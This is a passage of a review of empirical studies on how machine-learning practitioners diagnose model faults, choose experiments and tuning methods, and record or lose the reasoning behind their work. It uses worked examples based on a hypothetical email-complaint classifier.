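A team with many faults has to choose which slices to investigate. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants, who worked in cybersecurity, looked into a group of errors only when they were systematic and affected many customers. This is a sensible way to manage a long queue, but it leaves rare faults until last, even serious ones. Most of Balayn and colleagues' participants also started with the most common errors. Two experienced participants preferred to start with the rarest. They believed rare errors show what is difficult for the model, and that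 solving them could also solve the common ones. The study could not show which approach finds more faults because there was no model to run.

### Thinking of possible causes

Participants in Balayn and colleagues' study compared groups of images to work out why the room classifier failed. For example, they looked at how kitchens misclassified as dining rooms differed from kitchens classified correctly. One participant wanted a random sample of kitchens to see how varied they were. Some also used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced a prediction.

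Most of the participants' hypotheses were about which features the model had learned to use. It might rely on something irrelevant, miss an important sign of a kitchen, or give too much weight to tables, which are also found in dining rooms. Three people considered unknown unknowns, which are mistakes a model makes with high confidence because of a gap in its training data. Participants also considered the image itself, since a bedroom is hard to recognise if the bed is out of view.

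The experienced participants worked by elimination. They began with the model's design and simple statistics about the data, such as the number of images in each class, then moved to the training settings and how the intern had processed the images. They left the content of the images until the end, and one said, "Looking at the images is the last step." Less experienced people usually started with the data because they understood it better than the model's inner workings.

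The experts' order is practical, because trying another setting takes little of a person's time, while looking through thousands of pictures takes a lot. But the researchers had planted the faults in the content of the images, so an expert who tried several designs and reached a good score on the intern's test data might stop and never find them. The engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study preferred to work on the data first when they wanted to improve a model. Many had inherited a model that was already running, so they had less reason to question its design.

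The comparison between experts and beginners calls for some caution because the least experienced group had only four members and Balayn and colleagues label some participants inconsistently. For instance, they list participant 8's experience as high in the main text and low in the appendix.

People at every level seemed to suspect mostly the kinds of fault they already knew. Some beginners assumed better data would fix every problem, and forgot that settings chosen for a small dataset may not suit a larger one. Few participants mentioned privacy or deliberate attacks on the model. One said fairness was not a concern here, although kitchens and dining rooms look different in different parts of the world. None had been taught a procedure for handling failures, and they had learned their methods from colleagues, blog posts and their own projects.

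A list of known faults could help practitioners find out why a model fails. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) compiled one for deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*. They examined 1,059 items from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Stack Overflow, where they ask each other questions. They found 149 that concerned faults specific to deep learning and sorted these into 65 types. They then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, who supplied 226 more examples and 27 more types, bringing the total to 92 types.

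Interviews therefore contributed 29% of the types and 60% of the examples. Humbatova and colleagues explain that people mostly use the two websites to post about problems with code, and seldom about a badly chosen model or training process. A researcher using only public records would have missed many of the faults that practitioners remember. The researchers then showed 15 broader categories to another 21 developers. At least half had experienced each of 13 categories, and 24% had experienced the least common one.

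The list is almost certainly incomplete. The researchers stopped reading items when a round produced no new broad categories, which they took as a sign of saturation. But that round still produced 13 new types of fault, and later interviews added two more broad categories. The list also doesn't show which of the 92 types to suspect first, which is what practitioners need the most help with.

*Trials and Tribulations of Developers of Intelligent Systems* (Hill, Bellamy and colleagues, 2016), a study of application developers, suggests that this difficulty is not new. According to Shankar and colleagues' summary, it reports that the early stages of building a model, such as choosing features and training, were especially challenging, and it describes the process as "magic". This could mean that the skill can't be written down, or only that it hasn't been.

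### Testing a cause before repairing it

Programmers who debug ordinary software are supposed to form a hypothesis and test it before changing the program. Balayn and colleagues' participants mostly skipped the test. They made a change that might help, retrained the model, and checked whether the score improved. When they suspected the model's design or settings, they often had no particular hypothesis. One experienced participant described trying different designs "dumbly at the beginning" to find out whether the design was the problem.

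Only three of the 18 proposed testing the existing model on images they had found or altered for the purpose. Suppose a practitioner suspects that the model recognises kitchens by their white surfaces. She can cover everything in a picture that isn't white and see whether the model's confidence in the label "kitchen" rises. If it does, her hypothesis becomes more likely. The test takes seconds and requires no training, but the altered picture looks unlike any real room, so the result is only suggestive.

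Retraining is slower and is often a weaker test. If the practitioner adds 500 pictures of kitchens that aren't white and the score rises, the colours may have made the difference, or the model may have benefited from seeing more kitchens. Repairs can also change several things at once. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) compared faulty programs with their corrected versions and used Humbatova and colleagues' list to name what each correction had changed. Some corrections belonged to more than one type, such as a change to both the model's final layer and the way it measured its errors during training. A good score after such a repair shows that the combination works, but not which part was needed.

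The invented email example needs a more careful test because at least three explanations fit its figures. The zero may cause the errors, because it also stands for a customer who has never complained. The app messages may instead be so short, and so different from the training emails, that the model would fail on them even with the right number. Or the app's records may have the two labels swapped, so that the team is counting correct answers as mistakes. This is realistic, since four of the engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study mentioned accidentally flipping labels. If swapped labels were the whole explanation, the model's real accuracy on the slice would be 65%.

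The engineer can check the labels by reading a hundred of the messages herself. If they are right, she asks a colleague to find the true number of past complaints for 400 of the app messages, replaces the zeros with those numbers, and runs the same model again without retraining it. The words, the labels and the model stay the same, so only the restored number can have changed the answers. If accuracy rises from 35% to about 92%, the missing feature explains the failure. If it stays near 35%, the cause lies elsewhere. If it rises to around 60%, the missing feature is only part of the problem. With 400 messages, chance would rarely shift any of these figures by more than about five points.

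Restoring the true number tests the explanation on the emails that actually failed. Putting zeros into ordinary emails and seeing whether accuracy falls would be easier, but it could mislead her. Ordinary emails are longer, and the model may be able to classify them from their words alone, while for a short message from the app it depends on the customer's history. Accuracy would then hardly fall, and she would wrongly rule out the missing feature as the cause.

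### Faults that start upstream

Even if the test succeeded, the engineer still wouldn't know why the number was missing. The app might identify customers by phone number while the database lists them by email address. In that case, the fault began with a decision by the app's developers, who may never have heard of the complaint model.

Some of the real faults Shankar and colleagues heard about were similar. At one company, the value the system filled in for missing features had become corrupted. At another, half the entries in a feature were missing for a "long time" before anybody noticed. Another engineer had forgotten to remove special characters, such as apostrophes, from the text going into a language model.

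Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) studied data-quality problems in high-stakes uses of machine learning. They used the term "data cascades" for errors that compound as they pass through a system. Shankar and colleagues report that Sambasivan's team found practitioners had worked too fast and tried to raise their models' scores by adjusting hyperparameters instead of improving the data. These practitioners also seemed poorly prepared to recognise problems involving the people who supplied the data or used the results.

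That agrees with Balayn and colleagues' study, in which many experts said they would try other designs and settings before looking at the images. In the email example, an engineer with the same habit might tune the model against the old test data and raise its score from 94% to 95%, but the model would still misunderstand most messages from the app. To find the fault, she would have to ask how the data reach the model, which usually means talking to another team.

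### Choosing a repair

Balayn and colleagues sort the repairs their participants suggested into four groups. People could change the data, for example by adding pictures of unusual beds or covering up cats that appeared only in dining rooms. They could change the training, perhaps by making mistakes on difficult classes count for more. They could choose a different model design. Or they could leave the model alone and change the system around it, for instance by sending doubtful pictures to a person. Changes to the model's design came mainly from the experienced participants. One of the others reported "hitting a wall" there and needing to understand the model better.

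When a model is already in use, engineers often add a rule instead of retraining it. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study ran a system that picks out names in text, and it kept failing to recognise the Egyptian president because people write his name in so many ways. To retrain the model, the team would have had to go through all the training data and relabel it, so the engineer added a rule that looks for similar spellings. Another engineer's customer-service chatbot sometimes made up a business's opening hours, so the team blocked any suggested reply that contained a time of day.

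A rule like this can work even if nobody knows why the model fails, and it restores the service quickly. But rules accumulate over time, and one engineer considered it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might by then depend on them. Anyone who then investigates a strange answer has to check the rules as well as the model. Teams also keep an older or simpler model ready to take over, which gives them time to look for the cause, although nothing forces them to look.

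The right repair in the email example depends on the test result. If the true history restores accuracy, the team should correct the lookup. In the meantime, it could send app messages to a person, but that would be expensive because they make up a fifth of all the email. If the true history makes no difference, correcting the lookup would not help, and the team should collect and label messages from the app. Without the test, a team that had found the slice would have to guess between these two plans.

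### Checking for new damage

A repair can improve one group of cases and harm another. Suppose the team can't correct the lookup, so it retrains the email model on data in which some of the complaint histories are deliberately blank. Accuracy on the app messages rises from 35% to 85%, but accuracy on the other emails falls from 92.5% to 90% because the model now relies less on a useful feature. Overall live accuracy rises from 81% to 89%. On a day with 10,000 emails, the new model makes 1,000 fewer mistakes on app messages and 200 more on the rest. The team may well accept that, unless the 200 additional mistakes affect its most important customers, which the overall score doesn't show.

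Most of Shankar and colleagues' participants looked for such damage by releasing changes in stages. A new version went to a test system, then to a small share of users, then to more, and an engineer reviewed the results before each step. Several companies gave particular attention to important customers. Staged release limits the harm from a bad repair, but it only reveals problems that show up in the team's chosen measurements within the time the team allows.

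Ten of the 18 engineers also said they add live failures to their validation data. At one small company, every failed prediction went into a queue, which three people met weekly to review. Analysts then collected more cases of the same kind, and later versions of the model had to handle those too. Adding failures to the validation data also preserves what the team has learned, so a new engineer who has never heard of the original failure will still find out if her change brings it back.

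### Faults that only a suspicious reader finds

Some faults get past all of these checks. Several engineers mentioned data leakage, which they typically discovered only after a release, when the model had already made wrong predictions. They felt it would be tedious to think of every possible leak in advance. Three engineers had forgotten to set the random seeds on computers that were training a model in parallel.

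Most of the other bugs in the interviews came up only once. Shankar and colleagues conclude that bugs in live systems follow a "heavy-tailed" distribution, meaning that a few kinds are common and many are rare. That is plausible, but 18 interviews aren't enough to establish it. Nobody counted the bugs at these companies, and an engineer with an hour to talk is more likely to describe a strange bug than a routine one. The finding also depends on how finely the bugs are categorized, since a corrupted fill-in value and a half-empty feature could count as two unique bugs or as two examples of bad input data.

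The engineers' stories suggest that experience helps because the symptom alone rarely reveals the cause. Bugs with different causes produced the same few symptoms, such as the gap between offline and live accuracy. After tracking down enough of these bugs, six participants had become what Shankar and colleagues call paranoid about their models, even when the scores looked good.

One of them, a manager who worked on autonomous vehicles, gave an example. A colleague had written data augmentation code with two variables swapped. Data augmentation makes altered copies of training examples, such as brighter or rotated images, so that the model learns from more variety. The code ran without an error message, and the model's training accuracy was high. Somebody noticed the mistake while reviewing the code, and the manager believed that the team could have found it only through "someone just curiously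 reading the code".

That may be too pessimistic. Depending on which variables were swapped, a programmer might have noticed the error by displaying a few of the altered examples, and a team can put that check on a list. A list can also require a second person to read every change. It is less clear whether a list can make that person curious or help her decide which of a thousand correct-looking lines to doubt. The manager's story shows that suspicion helped find a bug once. An interview can't show how often equally suspicious people read the code and found nothing, or how many swapped variables remain because nobody looked.

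## How do practitioners choose the next experiment?

A model with no obvious fault can usually still be improved. A team whose complaint model gets 90% of emails right could label more emails, add a feature, try a larger model or adjust the learning rate, but it rarely has time for all four. Researchers have asked practitioners how they choose, watched students make such choices in a laboratory, and analysed a public log of nearly half a million training runs.

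### Asking eleven researchers and watching ten students

Patel, Fogarty and colleagues interviewed 11 researchers who had applied machine learning to problems in human-computer interaction, then gave ten participants a realistic task in a five-hour study (*Investigating statistical machine learning as a tool for software development*, 2008). Patel's doctoral dissertation, *Lowering the Barrier to Applying Machine Learning* (2012), describes the work in more detail. Programmers had trouble treating machine learning as an iterative process, understanding how data and code together produced a result, and measuring how well a model worked.

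The interviewees worked through much the same steps as the teams at Microsoft, and they often got stuck because they assumed that an earlier step was finished. One spent a long time trying different learning algorithms with help from machine-learning experts, but none of the algorithms worked. When the team went back to the features, a simple algorithm did well. Another interviewee's system used sensors to recognise people's activities and kept confusing two activities. The sensors could not distinguish them, so the team merged the two into one and adjusted the application.

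In the laboratory, ten graduate students had to build a program that recognises handwritten digits. All had studied some machine learning in class, so their behaviour is evidence about relative beginners. They worked for two hours, received 200 more digits written by four people, and worked for another two hours. Software regularly saved copies of their files, so Patel could rebuild almost everyone's model at different moments and test it on 2,000 new digits from 20 other people.

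Patel compares two participants in detail. One kept moving between collecting digits, changing features, trying algorithms and testing, and improved steadily to 84.7%. The other spent almost all of the first half on features and made little progress. That participant's model improved noticeably when the 200 new digits arrived, without significant changes to the features or the algorithm. The participant could have drawn more digits at any time, though only in one person's handwriting.

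Patel and colleagues also wanted the laboratory study to measure behaviour that interviewees had described. One interviewee's model had scored 85% to 90% in cross-validation and then worked badly for some users. Cross-validation splits the data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the others. If the split is random, examples from the same person appear in both the training and test data, which raises the score because the model has already been trained on that person's style. Holding out all of one person's examples at a time avoids this problem.

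All ten participants split their data randomly and overestimated their models' accuracy, by an average of 11 points. One had begun to hold out one person's digits but switched because the software made random splitting easier. An interviewer would probably not have learned this. Participant 2 estimated an accuracy of 98% and stopped early, but the model got only 75.3% of the new digits right. Before stopping, participants also used the inflated scores to decide which changes to keep.

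| Participant | Own estimate | Accuracy on new digits | Training examples | Kept a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.8% | 84.7% | 688 | Yes |
| 2 | 98.0% | 75.3% | 200 | No |
| 3 | 89.1% | 78.3% | 258 | No |
| 4 | 95.6% | 82.9% | 250 | No |
| 5 | 91.3% | 84.7% | 425 | Yes |
| 6 | 90.4% | 78.0% | 230 | No |
| 7 | 72.0% | 56.9% | 200 | No |
| 8 | 26.5% | 22.8% | 200 | No |
| 9 | 92.8% | 78.8% | 320 | Yes |
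| 10 | 93.4% | 84.4% | 500 | Yes |

Four participants kept a log of what they had tried and how well it had worked, either on paper or in file names. Their models averaged 83% on the new digits, compared with 66% for the others (74% without participant 8's very poor model). Patel concludes that tracking experiments can help people build better models. That may be true, but the same four also used the most training examples. The extra data could explain the difference, or the four may have been more careful people.

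### Changing the data first, and a little at a time

Engineers who maintain models in commercial use have more settled habits. Nine of the 18 interviewed by Shankar and colleagues recommended trying to give the model more context, usually through new features, before changing the model itself. A new feature can supply information that the model didn't have, such as a customer's past complaints, while a different model can only make better use of the information already there. A manager in banking added that keeping the model fixed makes each experiment faster, so changing it "shouldn't be our first move".

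Shankar and colleagues cite Patel and colleagues as older research that found work on the model more fruitful, and suggest that modelling software was less mature at the time. But the cases in Patel's dissertation fit the engineers' advice. The interviewee whose algorithms were failing got past the problem by changing the features, and the student who was stuck made progress when new data arrived.

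Adding enough examples to keep improving a model takes a lot of work. A manager who worked on autonomous vehicles told Shankar and colleagues that it takes exponentially more data to keep getting linear improvements. For example, if every doubling of the data adds one point of accuracy, a team needs eight times as much data to gain three points, and it has to label all of it. A good new feature may give the same gain with the examples the team already has.

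Ideas for features often come from other people. Two engineers described successful projects that started as Slack conversations, and one of them looks to data scientists for things that correlate with what the model has to predict. A third engineer does small favours for other teams to be able to ask for their help later. So choosing a good experiment depends partly on knowing whom to ask, which a laboratory study of people working alone can't capture.

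Seven engineers said they keep each code change small because small changes are quicker to review, easier to validate and less likely to conflict with a colleague's work. As with repairs, a small change also makes it clearer what caused an improvement. Six engineers make most of their changes in a configuration file, a list of settings that the training program reads, instead of editing the program.

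Some experiments are too big for this routine. For these, two engineers copy the whole codebase and edit the copy, which is fast but can leave a company with diverging versions of its code. One of them used to hear many complaints that model developers ignore good software practice, and came to think they did so because strict practice was "contradictory to the agility of analysis and exploration", rather than because they were lazy.

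Engineers on experienced teams agreed on a product metric with managers, analysts or customers before the first release, and took a change further only if it improved that metric. At a company that makes a website builder, for example, a change might have to increase subscriptions significantly. Most experiments don't reach production. Constant experimentation produces many versions of a model, and a team needs only the best of them, so Shankar and colleagues object to the popular claim that machine learning is failing because 90% of models never reach production.

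### Fast experiments or well-chosen ones

Two managers at large companies gave advice that seems contradictory. One, who worked on autonomous vehicles, accepted that people have principled arguments for why an idea should work, but thought "scary high experimentation velocity" mattered most. The team's main performance indicator was its rate of experimentation. The other, who worked in advertising, had noticed a compulsion to use every available machine and called it "keeping your GPUs warm". GPUs are the processors that do most of the computing when a large model trains. This manager thought that people who worry about leaving them idle run a lot of experiments without working out which would be most valuable.

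The managers may disagree less than it seems. Speed can mean a short wait between having an idea and seeing the result. Shankar and colleagues, for example, describe going from a new idea to a trained model in a day. A short wait makes it easier to choose experiments carefully, because the engineer can use each result to plan the next one. Speed does conflict with careful choice if a company rewards the number of experiments, because an engineer can raise that number by launching 50 slight variations on one idea, the practice the advertising manager objected to.

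Thinking also takes time that an engineer could spend on more experiments. If she works *H* hours a week, spends *t* hours on each experiment, and each has a probability *p* of improving the model, then on average

$$\text{improvements per week} = \frac{H}{t}\,p$$

Suppose a practitioner works 40 hours a week and needs two hours to set up an experiment and read the result. She completes 20 a week, and if one in 20 helps, she finds one improvement. If she spends four more hours thinking about each choice, she completes fewer than seven. To find more than one improvement a week, she then needs a success rate above 15%, three times the original rate. If the extra thinking only doubles her success rate, she would do better to think less, provided that computing is cheap.

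Nobody in the interviews reported a success rate, so the interviews cannot show which manager's advice would suit another team. That probably depends on how well the team understands the problem. When people have little idea what will work, thinking harder about an experiment may hardly change its chance of success. Careful choice matters more when training runs are expensive, because each failure wastes computing time as well as the engineer's time.

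Several engineers had come to prefer a guided search, in which the result of one experiment helps decide the next. Four found it hard to keep track of many experiments running in parallel, even when they had enough machines. One who worked on recommender systems used to test many ideas at once, but became much more productive by concentrating on one idea for a week. To choose well, engineers must remember what they have and haven't tried, which the advertising manager called the "exploration frontier". They were glad to let software run and record their experiments, but they wanted to choose the next one themselves. Shankar and colleagues say this agrees with Doris Xin's interview research on automated machine learning, in which software searches for good models and settings.

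The interviews took place before AI agents commonly wrote and ran experiments. An agent that does this well would reduce *t*, making it more attractive to try many things. But it would not make training runs cheaper, and someone would still have to interpret the results.

### What a cheap search can miss

Testing small changes separately, as the engineers prefer, takes far less computing than testing every combination. Suppose the email team has 12 yes-or-no choices to make, such as whether to remove signatures or use a larger model. There are 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. If each takes four hours to train on one GPU, training them all takes 16,384 GPU-hours, or about 43 days on 16 GPUs. Training the current model and then each change by itself takes only 13 runs, or 52 GPU-hours, which 16 GPUs can finish in four hours.

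But changes can depend on each other. Suppose one choice is whether to use a larger model and another is whether to add 50,000 older emails with less reliable labels. The four possible results are:

| | Current data | Older emails added |
|---|---|---|
| **Current model** | 90% | 89% |
| **Larger model** | 89% | 93% |

Each change loses one point by itself, so a team that tests them separately rejects both. Together they gain three points. If the effects simply added up, the combination would lose two points, so the interaction between them is worth five:

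$$93 - 89 - 89 + 90 = 5$$

The larger model may have memorised the small training set, and the current model may be too simple to learn from the older emails without getting worse at the new ones.

The team could also test every pair. Twelve choices make 66 pairs, which would add 264 GPU-hours and bring the total to 316, still less than 2% of what the full search would take. The team would then find this combination but could miss one that needs three changes at once.

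An engineer who looks into a failed experiment may need only one more run. If the larger model's accuracy rose to 99% on the training data but fell on the validation data, she would suspect memorisation and try the larger model again with more emails, using 56 GPU-hours in total. Experimental judgment is most valuable in cases like this, and a rule that accepts or rejects changes based on the validation score would not replace it.

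She also has to allow for chance. An accuracy of 90% measured on 1,000 validation emails has a standard error of nearly one percentage point, so the two small losses might be due to chance. Chance is a bigger problem in the full search. If all 4,096 versions had a true accuracy of 90% and their scores varied independently, the highest score would still be about 93%. Models tested on the same emails tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect, but the team would need fresh test data to measure the winner's true accuracy.

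Patel describes another reason to return to rejected ideas. When a team discovers an error in its data or testing method, it can no longer trust its earlier comparisons. Features that seemed useful may not be, and ideas that failed may work now. A team that keeps track of only its current best model has no list of ideas to revisit.

### Almost half a million training runs

In *How Developers Iterate on Machine Learning Workflows*, Xin, Ma and colleagues knew of no statistical evidence for the common belief that practitioners work by trial and error. They turned to published papers on applied machine learning, which are a poor record of trial and error because authors seldom report everything they tried.

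Lee (2020), in *Demystifying a Dark Art*, used a more direct record, a December 2019 copy of the OpenML database. OpenML is a website where people share datasets, training runs and scores. Lee removed runs by bots and by the site's own developers, then kept the remaining runs that used scikit-learn and had a suitable score. That left 475,297 runs by 295 people on 793 tasks. The score was the AUC, which for a two-category task is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

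Lee grouped the runs into sequences, each containing one person's attempts at one task in chronological order. Nobody had recorded whether a person or a program chose each run, so Lee inferred it mainly from the timing. Long, irregular gaps between runs suggested that someone was making changes by hand, while short, regular gaps suggested that a program was working through a list. The rules classified 2,181 sequences as manual, 208 as automated and 168 as mixed. Lee checked some of these classifications by eye, including five of each type after settling the rules.

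A run counted as wasted if it came after the sequence had reached its best score. People working by hand wasted 31% of their runs, compared with 47% in automated sequences. That averaged one wasted run per manual sequence and 1,026 per automated sequence. Lee concludes that manual work is more efficient.

The percentages are weaker evidence of skill than they look, because short sequences waste a smaller share by chance. If *n* runs come in random order, the best is equally likely to be in any position, and the expected wasted share is

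$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This is 25% for two runs, 33% for three and almost 50% for a thousand. Manual sequences were very short, partly because the rules classed every sequence of one or two runs as manual. Automated sequences often had thousands of runs. The reported 31% and 47% are therefore close to what one would expect if nobody had learned anything from one run to the next. People may still have chosen well, but a fair test would compare sequences of the same length.

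Automated and mixed sequences reached a best AUC about 3% higher than manual sequences on the same task. Lee attributes this to their wider search, which covered more ways of preparing the data and many more hyperparameter values. But manual and automated sequences improved by similar amounts from their first run to their best, 6.6% and 7.1% on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people who automated their search may have had a better first attempt, perhaps because they were more experienced. This isn't certain, because the averages cover different mixtures of tasks, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole 3% to automation.

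In the log's manual sequences, people switched to another model and changed nothing else in 45% of runs, changed only the model's hyperparameters in 28%, and changed only the data preparation in fewer than 1%. This looks like the opposite of what the engineers told Shankar and colleagues, but the engineers' advice concerned a kind of experiment that OpenML mostly rules out. OpenML supplies a fixed dataset that is often already clean, so a user can't collect more examples or ask a colleague for a new feature.

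It can be hard to know when to stop tuning a model. In one sequence, a user who wanted to predict how molecules would affect a biological system tried several models and chose the best, a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The user then adjusted its hyperparameters by hand for the rest of the sequence, which raised the AUC by only 0.004. A gain that small might matter in a competition but not in a product, and the log doesn't record which the user had in mind.

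Lee proposes combining the two styles by first searching quickly across different models and ways of preparing the data, then tuning the most promising ones in detail. Like testing the 12 changes one at a time, this could miss a model that is good only with unusual settings. But it would avoid the thousands of runs that some automated searches used on unpromising models.

### Reasons that a log can't show

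The OpenML log shows what people ran and in what order, but not why. For instance, people who had just tried a multi-layer perceptron, a basic kind of neural network, used it again in the next run only 3.3% of the time. They might have found it too slow, been disappointed by its score, or wanted only a quick comparison. Lee leaves the reason to later research. Like other logs, OpenML's omits the ideas that people rejected without running them, and those ideas matter most in a guided search.

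Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioner Motives to Select Hyperparameter Optimization Methods*, interviewed 20 practitioners, 14 of them in universities, about how they choose hyperparameters and why they do it that way. The interviewees averaged about five years' experience, though four had less than two. The researchers then based an online questionnaire on the results. Seventy-one people answered the questions about methods and goals, but only 31 finished it.

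The interviewees mainly used four methods to choose hyperparameters: manual tuning, grid search, random search and Bayesian optimisation. Grid search tries every combination from a short list of values for each hyperparameter, while random search tries combinations at random. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the settings affect performance and uses it to choose the next trial. It usually needs fewer trials than grid search to find good settings, so Hasebrook and colleagues wanted to know why many people still choose grid search or tune by hand.

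Practitioners choose experiments partly for reasons other than a high score. Of those surveyed, 97% had aimed for better performance, but 76% had also wanted to save effort and 69% had wanted to understand their model better. Interviewees who tuned by hand said it let them form a hypothesis about a setting, test it straight away and see how the model responded. One had altered a standard model so much that the team didn't know what problems to expect, and tuned by hand to spot them sooner. If some OpenML users had similar goals, their lower scores don't mean they chose badly.

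Practitioners also chose tuning methods for reasons that had little to do with the model. Two academics used grid search because they would have had to explain Bayesian optimisation in their papers. A scientist tuned by hand to avoid arguing with colleagues over shared computers. Another interviewee said that no optimiser, however good, would be worth using without a convenient dashboard for managing the machines. Someone who saw only the logs could easily mistake these choices for ignorance of better methods.

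Three of the scientists interviewed tuned by hand to save computing time because they believed they could predict how particular settings would affect the model, in a way the software could not. The survey gives this belief little support. Respondents who had tuned by hand to reduce computation generally felt they had not succeeded, while those who had used Bayesian optimisation were more positive. Both groups were judging their own success, and the survey did not measure how much computing they used.

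Hasebrook and colleagues know of no hard evidence that tuning by hand beats advanced methods, and they cite cases in which the advanced methods did better. They explain that the question is hard to settle because people who tune by hand usually record only the values they tried, so their reasons for choosing them are lost. A researcher could address this by giving a practitioner and an optimiser the same number of runs and asking the practitioner to write down a reason and a predicted score before each one. If the predictions were no better than guesses, a good final result would be due more to luck than to understanding the model.

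## What do practitioners' records and recollections leave out?

Suppose the email engineer corrects 2,000 labels instead of training a larger model. The corrected labels stay in the data, but her reasons for choosing that experiment usually aren't kept with them. A researcher who arrives a year later can search her files for those reasons or ask her to remember them. Interview studies and fieldwork show that much of the reasoning never gets into the files, and psychologists have found problems with asking people to recall their reasons.

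Many of the people in these studies analyse data for companies or universities and build predictive models only some of the time. But they work much like machine-learning practitioners, trying something in code, looking at the result and trying something else.

### Why failed attempts disappear

For *Enterprise Data Analysis and Visualization* (2012), Kandel, Paepcke and colleagues interviewed 35 analysts at 25 organisations, from start-ups with fewer than ten employees to corporations with tens of thousands. They asked the analysts to talk through recent tasks, usually at their own workplace. Twenty-five of the 35 regarded their intermediate code and data as "ad hoc", "experimental" or "throw-away", and rarely documented it. One analyst estimated that eight out of ten hypotheses were dead ends, and had no way to warn colleagues not to look for a correlation that had turned out not to exist.

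Throwing this work away can be reasonable for the person who did it. Suppose a dead end takes a day (480 minutes) to explore, and there is a 10% chance that a colleague will later have the same idea. A note about the failure saves time only if the colleague finds it, so with a probability *q* of finding it,

$$\text{expected saving} = 0.10 \times q \times 480 \text{ minutes}$$

If colleagues always find such notes, each one saves 48 minutes on average. If they find only one in four, it saves 12 minutes, which is less than the 15 minutes it might take to write. Eighteen of the analysts in Kandel and colleagues' study said it was difficult to search for data or code that someone else had produced, so a low chance of finding a note is realistic. Any time saved also goes to someone other than the person who wrote the note.

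Successful work was also hard to trace. Analysts often shared their results, but they shared their scripts least, even though the scripts would have shown how they got those results. One described finding an interesting insight at a weekly meeting and then repeating the whole process a year later. Analysts also lost track of which operations they had performed and why. At a large retail company, the director of six teams received conflicting figures for the same measure because analysts had made different assumptions and mostly had not mentioned them.

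Most of this knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, like the "tribal knowledge" about datasets at Microsoft. One line could record that a correlation isn't there or that two teams define turnover differently.

Software can now automatically save the settings and score of a training run, even one that fails. But as with the OpenML logs, the reason for the run is missing unless someone types it in. The records may also be scattered. Garcia (2024), in *Interactive Lab Notebooks for Robotics Researchers*, interviewed researchers who kept their experimental data in various, often incompatible tools, which made results hard to trace and reproduce.

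### What a notebook keeps

Many practitioners experiment in a computational notebook, a document that combines code, results and ordinary text. Jupyter is the most popular kind. A notebook consists of cells, which the user can run separately and in any order.

Suppose the engineer trains the email model in one cell with a learning rate of 0.01 and sees a score of 88%. She changes the number to 0.001 and runs the cell again. The new score replaces the old one, and unless she copied the first setting and score somewhere, both are gone. Jupyter numbers the runs in order, so if the cells in her finished notebook are numbered 1, 2 and 17, a reader can tell that she ran something 14 other times, but not what it was. If she restarts the notebook and runs it from top to bottom before sharing it, the cells will be numbered 1, 2 and 3, and the reader won't be able to tell that there were other runs.

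For *Exploration and Explanation in Computational Notebooks* (2018), Rule, Tabard and Hollan downloaded 1.23 million public notebooks from GitHub. Of those that contained results, 44% had cells run out of order. The true share is probably higher, since some authors will have rerun their notebooks in order before uploading them. More than a quarter of all notebooks had no explanatory text. However, many seem to have been coursework, since "udacity" and "nanodegree" (an online school and its courses) were among the ten most common words in the project descriptions.

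The researchers then read 145 notebooks from projects linked to academic publications, whose authors had more reason to explain themselves. Of these notebooks, 77% had some text besides headings. Among those with such text, it described the steps of the analysis in 88% but explained the reasoning in only 34%. So about a quarter of the 145 notebooks (0.77 × 0.34 = 26%) explained the reasoning in text.

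Authors can also write comments inside the code, but only a tenth of the notebooks with comments used them to explain reasoning. Half used them to switch off alternative pieces of code, by marking lines as comments so that the computer skips them. These lines are among the few traces of rejected ideas in a published notebook, and authors seldom explain why they rejected those ideas.

Rule and colleagues also interviewed 15 academic analysts about notebooks they had recently worked on. One had wanted Jupyter to keep track of everything and was sad that it didn't. Another had run the same analysis with four settings and couldn't decide whether to keep four cells or write a note listing the settings. This analyst sometimes got frustrated and started a new notebook. Mary Beth Kery and colleagues, who interviewed 21 data scientists for *The Story in the Notebook* (2018), report that people who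 tried to keep a detailed history ended up with notebooks that were harder to read. As they worked, participants shaped their notebooks into a narrative, mainly by arranging the cells and less often by writing explanations.

A tidied notebook can therefore give a misleading picture of how the work went. It might load the emails, remove the folder names, train the model and report a score of 90%. But the engineer may have trained the model first, seen a score of 99%, distrusted it and spent two days looking for data leakage before removing the folder names. The short version is more useful to a colleague who wants to reuse the model, but a newcomer who wants to learn when to distrust a score needs a record of the investigation too.

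Researchers can recover some of this by comparing successive versions of a notebook. *Code Code Evolution* (Raghunandan, Roy and colleagues, 2023) did this and found that people annotate, document and branch their analyses over time. The method can only compare versions that were saved, so if someone changes and runs a cell ten times between two saves, the versions in between are lost.

Some of Rule and colleagues' participants had social reasons for not recording more. One said that the head of the lab usually wanted to see the plots and didn't care about the code. Another had met colleagues who feared that publishing a notebook would expose them to more criticism than it was worth. A third pointed out that laboratory biologists are trained to write down a hypothesis, the steps and a conclusion, while nobody had trained the analysts to do this. This suggests that training could improve the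 records.

The same participant said that people had to stop and ask why they were doing something only during initial planning, in lab meetings and when writing the paper. If so, an analyst may first put a reason into words weeks after making the choice, for an audience that expects a good one. An interviewer could then mistake the reason given at the lab meeting for what the analyst was thinking when making the choice.

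### The paths that a paper omits

Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, interviewed nine scientists about analyses they had already published. Five worked in human-computer interaction and the others in biology or geography. The researchers read each paper and its analysis scripts beforehand. They first asked the scientist to recall other ways of doing the analysis, then went through a checklist of common decisions, and then brought up alternatives they had prepared. This is a better check for omissions than an ordinary interview because the researchers could find attempts in the scripts that the scientist had forgotten or preferred not to mention.

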